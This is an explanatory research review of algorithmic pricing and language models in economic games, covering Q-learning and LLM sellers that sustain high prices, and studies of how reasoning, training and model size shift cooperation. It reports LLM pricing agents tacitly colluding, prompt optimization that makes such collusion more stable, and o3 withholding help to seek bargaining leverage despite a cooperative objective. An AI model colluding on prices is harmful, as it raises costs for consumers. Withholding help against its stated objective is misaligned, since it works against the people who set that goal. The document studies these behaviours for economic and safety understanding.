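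Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one seller to undercut the other for one round. The rival then cut its own price, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Sellers that could not remember the previous round, and so could not punish an undercut, priced close to the competitive level. With a discount factor of 0.35, sellers gained only 16 percent of the possible extra profit.

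### Threats or a failure to learn

Many economists call high prices collusion only when sellers sustain them by punishing anyone who charges less. A seller may also charge a high price because it has not learned that a lower one would earn more. A better learner would discover the more profitable price, but it would have no reason to cut its price if it expected punishment that would make the cut unprofitable.

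Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, switched off learning and examined the strategies. They reproduced the original pattern, in which a one-round undercut was usually unprofitable. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after the other seller was forced to raise its own. In 914 pairs, the sellers returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible situation. Their return after an undercut is therefore weak evidence of a punishment scheme.

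A strategy that punishes any departure from the usual prices can still be part of an equilibrium, so the response to price increases isn't decisive. Another result is a more serious problem for the punishment account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each frozen rival, and it earned 17.5 percent more on average than continuing as before. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained. The test of a one-round undercut didn't reveal these gains because a seller can do better with a longer sequence of prices.

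This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which about half the sessions of the main experiment ended in equilibrium and sellers missed only 0.2 percent of their possible profit on average. A difference in training may explain part of the gap, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after 2 million rounds and restarted from random prices every 10,000 rounds.

Both teams found that cooperation depended on the particular partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, average prices fell from 67 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level to 13 percent. The learners had not found a real punishment strategy, although their tables had room for one. The researchers confirmed that the tables were large enough by writing some of these strategies in by hand.

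In theory, high prices can also arise without threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners settle on high prices without punishment, and others under which they learn something like grim trigger. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model that rules out every channel for collusion but still repeatedly produces prices above the competitive level.

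### More sophisticated learners

If poor learning keeps prices high, better learners should compete more, and on the whole they do. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found high prices with table-based Q-learning in every market they tried. Learners that use neural networks also kept prices high when sellers had limited capacity, but in the market described above, some colluded and some competed. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that table-based learners were the most prone to collusion, while PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a strategy directly, set the lowest prices. However, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes work in which sellers reached collusive prices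 sooner when a neural network replaced the table.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost. They paired seven kinds of learner in all 28 combinations for 10 million rounds, and 25 of the combinations ended at competitive prices. The main exception was a learning method called UCB paired with itself, which kept prices near the maximum.

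Learners often took a long time to reach competitive prices. Pairs settled within 10,000 rounds when each learner used its rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. Pairs that learned only from the prices they had tried took a median of 600,000 rounds. Sellers that changed prices once an hour would need 68 years to complete that many rounds, so slow learning alone could keep prices high for longer than most firms survive.

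### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each copy received the history of up to 100 past rounds and its own notes from the previous round. The researchers prompted each copy to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion.

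Prices were above the competitive level under both versions of the prompt, but one line made a large difference. The first version included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". Profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. The second version included a suggestion to try risky or aggressive options and a statement that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With this version, the average price was 1.69, and the sellers gained about 55 percent of the possible extra profit. GPT-4 answered correctly under both prompts when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the second prompt changed its behaviour without giving it new information.

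Fish and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models only as lone sellers. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, while GPT-3.5, two Claude models and a Llama model never did. The main two-seller experiment used only GPT-4, so it doesn't show how the weaker models would have competed. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting and the first prompt. GPT-5.2 gained about 43 percent of the possible extra profit, less than GPT-4 had. The agents also received their instructions in a different form, so the change of model may not be the only reason for the lower gain.

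Instructions moved prices even further in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5-mini. Two copies told to value future profit charged 2.31 on average. Copies told to care only about the current round charged 1.05, and copies told to value future profit but avoid collusion charged 1.04. With the demand in the example above, two sellers charging 2.31 would earn about 24 each, barely more than under competition, and two charging 1.05 would earn about 2. At 1.05, even a seller that cared only about the current round could have earned more by raising its price.

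Results for small models conflict. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models and found that the three proprietary ones, including GPT-5, earned more than competitive profits, while small open models mostly earned less. Yet *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that a reasoning model with only 7 billion parameters produced tacit collusion, and that larger versions behaved similarly. A model with low profits isn't necessarily competing, since sellers also lose money by charging more than the monopoly price.

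### Unequal sellers

Prices stayed high when the sellers' models differed moderately in size. Keppo and colleagues found that two copies of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. When a 14-billion-parameter model replaced one of them, the sellers charged 21 percent more, though they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the larger model ended up charging about 1.75, just below the smaller one's 1.80. With the demand used above, the larger model would earn about 34 a round at those prices and the smaller one 30.

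Differences in goals and information mattered more. Prices were 10 percent above the competitive level when one of the two 32-billion-parameter sellers cared only about current profit, and 7 percent above it when one could not see the other's past prices. The same model never reached stable high prices with a Q-learner, which did not respond to its attempts to keep prices steady.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in one market, using the cheapest models from four developers with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. When all four sellers were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, they gained 79 percent of the possible extra profit. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 72 percent, and four copies of a DeepSeek model gained 24 percent. Four copies of GPT-5 nano gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

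In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and did the most to keep prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts.

Language models can also exploit weaker learners. Bichler and colleagues found that the models earned more than slow learners by undercutting them before those learners had learned to compete, but this advantage mostly disappeared against learners that could evaluate every price. When two models competed, prices depended heavily on how the researchers deployed them. Pairs that chose a new price every round and could see their rival's past prices kept prices high, even though the cheapest seller won every customer. Pairs that updated their probabilities of choosing each price every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved towards competitive prices.

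### Would undercutting pay?

More capable sellers should correct high prices that come from poor learning. It is less clear what more capable language models would correct. GPT-4 mentioned a price war in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in its written plans, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such warnings could affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound games and replaced the model's notes. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

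The actual retaliation was mild. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, GPT-4 charged about 1 cent less in the next round. The estimates imply that this would grow to about 2 cents if the rival kept its price down. At that rate, if a seller permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival would drop only to about 1.87, and the seller would earn 39 a round instead of 34. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than the small price changes behind these estimates. If it didn't, GPT-4 was giving up profit, perhaps to avoid a price war, even though its rival would not have responded with one.

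*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) argues that high prices among GPT-4 sellers reflect intentional tacit collusion. Part of its evidence is that the same sellers chose the most profitable investment 99.8 percent of the time. But a seller that chooses investments well may not be able to predict how rivals will respond to a price cut.

A stronger model might notice that its rival hardly retaliates, and undercut it. It might also learn to retaliate hard enough to make undercutting unprofitable, which patient sellers in this market can easily do. Greater capability could therefore end cooperation that rests on an exaggerated fear of retaliation, or replace it with cooperation backed by a real threat. None of these experiments has established which is more likely.

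Firms can also improve the prompt without changing the model. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated search for more profitable prompts produced ones that made collusion between language models more stable and also worked in markets outside the search. Although the search aimed only at profit, the prompts included advice to keep a steady discount relative to the rival and avoid identical prices.

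## Explicit reasoning in language models

In the pricing experiments, a line or two of the prompt was enough to change the prices language models set. Asking a model to reason before answering can change its choices just as much. The claim that reasoning makes language models selfish rests largely on two studies from 2025, which found that models that reason give less to others.

### Giving less after reasoning

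*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from the experiments on time pressure that Rand and colleagues ran with people. Li and Shirado began with GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning unless a prompt asks for one. As in the human replication, four players share a common pool that the experimenters double, but each player must either keep all 100 points or contribute all of them. If everyone contributes, each player finishes with 200 points.

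GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado had it write five or six reasoning steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it contributed in a third of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. The prompt set no goal, but in one five-step example GPT-4o's last step included the goal of "maximizing self-interest".

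Li and Shirado then compared models from five developers, with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows the percentage of 100 trials in which each model cooperated. The last column shows the average share each model gave away in the dictator game, where it divides 100 points between itself and a partner.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Share given away |
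|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 50 → 10 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. Only the Claude and Qwen rows are comparisons of nominally the same model with reasoning on and off. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning barely affected Claude's cooperation but eliminated Qwen's. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected even without reasoning, so a model that answers directly isn't necessarily cooperative.

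The other three games measured whether a model would give up points to punish unfair behaviour. All five reasoning versions were less likely than their non-reasoning counterparts to punish a partner who had given them nothing. But when a stranger took points from someone else, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished slightly more often, while the other three punished less.

In the last experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20 percent of the time. Li and Shirado report total earnings of 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups. Four players who never contributed would hold 4,000 points after ten rounds, so these totals make sense only as gains above that amount. On that reading, each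 GPT-4o agent averaged about 198 points a round and each o1 agent about 119.

In mixed groups, GPT-4o agents contributed less as the rounds went on, and their contributions fell faster when the group had more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed a little more than they did in groups made up only of o1 agents. In groups with two agents of each model, 57.5 percent of agents contributed at the start and less than 50 percent did by the end. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents, at least in the early rounds, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total earnings.

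### A game with a choice of institutions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave groups of seven agents a way to enforce cooperation. All seven used the same model, and each of the 15 rounds had three stages:

1. Each agent joins one of two groups, only one of which allows punishments and rewards.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and split it equally among that group's members.
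3. Each agent receives another 20 tokens. In the group that allows sanctions, a member can spend a token to take three from another member or to give that member one.

Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Earnings per round |
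|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

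Llama-3.3-70B contributed over 90 percent of its tokens, about as much as people did in the experiment the game was based on. The people mostly punished free-riders, whereas the models mostly rewarded contributors.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish four types of behaviour. The four models without built-in reasoning became more cooperative over time or stayed highly cooperative. o1-mini's contributions declined towards zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept to a fixed amount, such as ten tokens, whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort both swung between cooperating and defecting, but the researchers could afford only one run of each, compared with five runs of each of the others.

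At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini agents contributed more but earned less, because they lost more tokens to punishment. Each punishment destroys four of the group's tokens, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. At high effort, contributions alone would have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, but each earned 37.0, having lost about 10.6 to punishment. At low effort, each lost about two. GPT-4o-mini, which has no built-in reasoning, also lost heavily to punishment and earned less than o1-preview. Groups of reasoning models tended to earn less in this game, but the gap was far less consistent than the one between o1 and GPT-4o.

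### Was free-riding a mistake?

Whether free-riding is a mistake depends on what a player wants and how likely the game is to continue, and neither study specified these. Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was "uncertain". In the repeated game, they added after each round that the same group would play again, but did not say which round would be the last. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* included the number of the current round but not of the last. They also included instructions to reason deeply about the best strategy, but no explicit goal.

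The table shows how likely another round must be for grim trigger to support full cooperation. For the game with sanctions, it assumes that all seven agents are in the same group and nobody punishes.

| Game | Rounds played | Last round announced? | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado, prisoner's dilemma | 1 | No | 50% |
| Li and Shirado, public goods | 1 or 10 | No | 33% |
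| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 15 | No | 56% |

A model that cares only about its own points and expects a single round should defect in the prisoner's dilemma and keep its points in the public goods game. If it thinks there is at least a 50% chance of another round, it could cooperate in equilibrium in either game, though free-riding remains an equilibrium in both. So in the single-round trials, o1 may have reasoned correctly towards a goal that the researchers hadn't given it.

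The ten-round results are harder to defend. When the others in its group rarely contribute, an o1 agent gains 50 points a round by withholding, unless contributing would encourage the others to contribute. Each agent may therefore have been choosing its best reply while the group missed an equilibrium that would have earned all of them much more. GPT-4o had high earnings, but it also contributed in 96 percent of single-round trials, so it may simply tend to contribute, which suited the ten-round game.

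In the game with sanctions, the threat of punishment can make contributing worthwhile even within a round. If all seven agents are in one group and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing, but loses 18 if each of the others punishes it once. But a selfish agent has little reason to pay to punish others, especially since the researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation for punishing free-riders.

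*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a clearer mistake. The agents had a cooperative objective, were rewarded for helping each other and lost nothing by doing so, so they had no incentive to hold back. OpenAI's o3 often withheld help anyway, and its private reasoning contained 373 uses of words and phrases such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate".

### Newer models in repeated games

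de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 over 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 5 points and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector got 7 and the exploited cooperator 2. The partners were programs. Some played a generous strategy that always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, and others played an extortion strategy.

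The three models cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. In the same experiment, human players and older models without built-in reasoning together averaged 74 percent with generous partners. The newer models' cooperation therefore depended heavily on how the partner behaved and was not lower in general.

The researchers also changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better for a player whatever the partner did. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated, 7 if only one did, and 3 if neither did. The older models still cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, often because they copied an uncooperative partner. The newer models cooperated in every round.

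However, the newer models didn't always choose the highest-scoring move in the prisoner's dilemma. They mostly refused to cooperate with extortionate partners, although cooperating is the best reply to a fixed extortion strategy in a long game. In the last round with generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected, which earned it more, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated.

Models can also cooperate in a single round if they have reason to think their partner will choose as they do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that every model tested except GPT-4o defected almost every time in an ordinary single-round prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt gave a score for how similar the partner was, six of the nine models cooperated more as the score rose, and began to cooperate fully between 60 and 80 percent similarity. Higher reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to the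 paper's formal model of when similarity makes cooperation worthwhile.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also found high cooperation, with rates between 89 and 95 percent through all 15 rounds. The game had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players could exchange messages but weren't told how long it would last. The study didn't compare the same models with less reasoning, so it shows only that these models can sustain cooperation when the end is hidden.

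Direct comparisons in open-ended games give mixed results. Contributions by o3-mini rose with reasoning effort. In Liu and colleagues' memory experiments, reasoning made little difference to average cooperation when models saw two past rounds and lowered it when they saw 80. Effort has mixed effects even in games where players mainly need to coordinate. In one test in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini scored lower with more effort. In another, more effort raised Claude Opus 5's rate of making the desired move from 0 to 74 percent.

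### Three explanations

When a model cooperates less after reasoning, it may have calculated its incentives correctly, applied a habit from training, or recognised a textbook game and recalled the standard answer. A game with neutral labels, a stated goal and a stated chance of another round could help separate these explanations. A model that calculates should be able to cooperate once that chance is high enough. A model that habitually gives the single-round answer would defect however high the chance was, and a model that relies on recognition would change its behaviour when researchers changed the story or the labels.

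Correct calculation fits the newer models' perfect score in the game where cooperating always gives the higher payoff, and it fits the way models responded to similarity. It fits o1-mini's behavior less well. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the multiplier on the common pool from 1.6 to 2.5, contributors lost less on each token and everyone had more to gain from cooperation. By the same calculation as in the table above, the chance of another round needed to sustain full contribution fell from 56 to 30 percent. Yet o1-mini's contributions fell from 27 percent of its tokens to 7 percent. This was a single run, so chance may explain part of the drop, but the result gives no sign that o1-mini was weighing future gains.

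A habit of giving the single-round answer could come from training. Li and Shirado point out that developers often judge reasoning on board games and exams, where success means beating others or finding the correct answer. A model trained this way might treat a social dilemma as an exam question whose correct answer is the equilibrium of a single round. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) shows that such training can carry over to games. After training on economics problems, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters reached equilibrium more often in games that were not in its training data.

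Training can also reduce cooperation when cooperating is an equilibrium. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open-weight models at three stages: after pretraining on text, after further training on example answers, and after training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played for 200 rounds and were told to maximise their long-run payoff, with a 99 percent chance of another round. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, with 40 past rounds visible and the most favourable payoffs, the average cooperation rate was 54 percent after pretraining, 16 percent after training on examples and 12 percent after the last stage.

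Most of the drop therefore came before training on preferences or rewards. But the pretrained models' cooperation may not have been deliberate, since they cooperated about half the time at all four payoff settings and the payoffs seemed to have little effect on their choices. Models at every stage wrote a rationale before choosing, so the comparison isolates the effect of training but not of reasoning. De Melo and colleagues found another sign that training matters. Even with thinking effort at its minimum, their newer models cooperated almost perfectly when cooperating always gave the higher payoff, which the older models had failed to do.

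Recognising a familiar game from cues in the prompt can affect how a model plays. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* named the public goods game, and about 36 percent of o1-mini's explanations for its contributions appealed to equilibrium or rational self-interest, compared with 4 percent for the increasingly cooperative models. When the researchers presented the same rules as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69 to 46 percent, again in a single run, while Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as before.

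Familiar words can also produce cooperation that reasoning then removes. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of four open-weight models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They measured how far play was from mutual defection. If both players cooperate equally often, half this distance is their cooperation rate, which gives these approximate figures:

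| Model | Answering directly | After step-by-step reasoning | After private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 15% | 67% |

The two reasoning prompts differed mainly in whether they asked for private reasoning, but they produced quite different cooperation rates. When the larger models reasoned privately, their results also varied widely between runs. The three larger models' full cooperation disappeared when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, so their direct answers reflected a response to familiar words more than a judgement about repeated play. Those words can't explain GPT-4o's generosity in Li and Shirado's games, which called the choices Option A and Option B, though "give" and "contribute" in the descriptions may have had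 a similar effect.

Recognising a game can also lead a reasoning model towards cooperation. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o identified a repeated prisoner's dilemma that the prompt had not named, and proposed tit for tat. The researchers then flipped the payoffs. GPT-4o's defection rate rose from 0 to 70 percent without reasoning steps, but only to 35 percent with them. Reasoning seems to have strengthened the model's assumption that it was playing the familiar game, in which tit for tat is a well-known strategy, and made it less responsive to the new payoffs.

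## Differences between model sizes, generations and developers

Cooperation may vary with a language model's size, generation or developer, as well as with its reasoning. Surveys of many models can show whether it does, but only if all the models play under the same conditions.

### Twenty-five models in ten-round games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a commons dilemma. Most of these ten games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt listed all earlier moves, stated the number of rounds and labelled the options with neutral letters.

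Average cooperation rates across the cooperation games ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The same models differed much less in games where players mainly need to coordinate, so a general inability to follow games probably doesn't explain the range.

Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell with each generation, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. GPT-5 Mini defected 94 percent of the time, a little less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini. Affonso mistakenly warns that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

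Cooperation does not rise or fall steadily with model size. The cooperation rate was 53.7 percent for GPT-4.1, 23.0 percent for GPT-5.3 and 48.4 percent for GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, it fell from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Within a generation, the larger model often cooperated more. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 15.1 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini more often, and GPT-4.1 most often. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time, while its small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 percent. Affonso suggests that larger models can better represent the cooperative norms in their training text.

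### Who played whom

Affonso ran two experiments. In one, sixteen models, most of them small, played one another, copies of themselves and programs with fixed strategies, with five trials for each pairing in each game. In the other, nine frontier models played only the programs, with one trial each. Many of the programs, such as tit for tat and grim trigger, reward cooperation. The smaller models also played GPT-5 Nano and other models that almost always defect.

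The choice of opponents matters because most of these models reciprocate. The table's last column averages two rates for each model: how often it cooperates after an opponent cooperates, and how often it does so after an opponent defects. This average estimates how often the model would cooperate if its opponents did so half the time. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation rate | Opponent had just cooperated | After cooperation / after defection | Estimate with equal opponents |
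|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programs | 72 | 72 | 93 / 5 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Programs and models | 40 | 50 | 69 / 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programs | 56 | 67 | 78 / 3 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Programs and models | 57 | 62 | 84 / 0 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | Programs | 54 | 68 | 72 / 2 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Programs and models | 39 | 52 | 63 / 6 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Programs and models | 15 | 32 | 35 / 6 | 20 |
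| GPT-5.4 | Programs | 48 | 66 | 65 / 5 | 35 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Programs and models | 6 | 32 | 11 / 3 | 7 |

After a rough adjustment for differences in opponents' behaviour, the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 shrinks from 32 points to 12, and the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini from 15 to 3. The adjustment may go too far, because a model that cooperates more gets more cooperation from a tit for tat program and so causes part of the difference in opponents' behaviour.

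The comparison of GPT-4.1 Mini with GPT-4.1 Nano needs less adjustment because both took part in the same experiment. Mini, the larger model, still cooperated more, by about 14 points. GPT-5 Mini also cooperated slightly more than GPT-5 Nano. These results support the idea that larger models cooperate more within a generation, but two pairs are a small sample.

A fairer survey would have every model play against both the same programs and other models. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses such a design on a small scale, in which GPT-5.2 and three other models play against four fixed programs and copies of themselves.

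### Does the developer matter more than capability?

Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning or generation does. The study supports this with a table of averages for each developer but does not formally test the claim.

Differences between the developers' averages account for about 40 percent of the variance in the published rates across the 25 models. Dividing the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. Dividing them by experiment, into the nine frontier models and the sixteen others, accounts for 36 percent, compared with about 4 percent for a random division. A model's developer therefore explains little more of the variance than its experiment does, and the experiments differ in both the models' capability and their opponents.

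Comparisons within each experiment avoid this problem. Among the frontier models, which all played programs, the four Claude models cooperated more than any other model. The OpenAI models ranged from 23 to 54 percent and the two Google models from 36 to 56 percent, so models from the same developer differed more than the two developers' averages did. In the other experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

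The evidence supports only the narrower claim that Anthropic's larger models of that period resembled one another and cooperated unusually often with programs that mostly reciprocate. These models were also close in age and capability, which may partly explain the resemblance.

Reasoning made little difference to cooperation in this survey. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 percent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated somewhat more often than V3 (36.6 percent compared with 31.0 percent). Li and Shirado had found that reasoning greatly reduced cooperation in single-round games for some models.

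The differences between developers also look smaller in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, where every model played against the same programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4 percent and Gemini 3 52.3 percent. In the previous generation, Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8 percent of the time and GPT-4o 42.9 percent. OpenAI's rate rose between generations, but the newer models also had to explain each choice, which may have affected their play.

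### Size within one family

Comparing models of different sizes from one family is a better test of the effect of size, if they all play copies of themselves under the same rules. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran such a test on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off. The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a ten-round public goods game. For the public goods game, the table shows the share of their points that players contributed in the last round.

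| Qwen3 model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Last-round contribution to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 85% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 95% | 0% |

Larger models mostly cooperated less in the public goods game, although contributions rose with size in the older Qwen2.5 family. In the other game, larger models mostly cooperated more. Models of the same size can also differ sharply between generations. Qwen1.5 with 7 billion parameters cooperated in 7 percent of rounds, and Qwen2.5 at the same size cooperated in all of them.

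Some of these differences may come from trivial features of the prompt. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, the 14-billion-parameter model's cooperation fell by 58 points. All these models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so frontier models may be less sensitive to such changes.

### The last round

Defecting in a known last round takes very little foresight, yet the models in Affonso's study behaved very differently from one another in that round. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

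| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 59 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 54 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 47 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before. Since it usually returned cooperation and rarely forgave a defection, the 57 percent probably means that it kept cooperating with most of the programs that were still cooperating with it. This fits de Melo and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round.

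Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. But Affonso acknowledges that the experiment cannot rule out that the models do not think about the end of the game.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of all rounds up to the ninth, then defected every time in the tenth. Affonso compares this to the 1982 reputation model, in which a rational player imitates tit for tat until near the end. A simpler explanation is that cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is the best plan against tit for tat and grim trigger programs. Following that plan takes no backward induction, because it only requires recognizing that nobody can punish a defection in the last round.

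Last-round defection does not increase steadily with capability. GPT-4.1, one of the older models, defected in the last round almost every time, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 cooperated more in that round than Sonnet 4.5 did.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested whether models respond to a known ending. They paired Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B with one another and with copies of themselves, for 15 pairings in total. When the models were told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in all ten. When they were told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 changed its behaviour, defecting in the last round of every game, including against itself, and never earlier. Each of its games therefore still had nine rounds of mutual cooperation.

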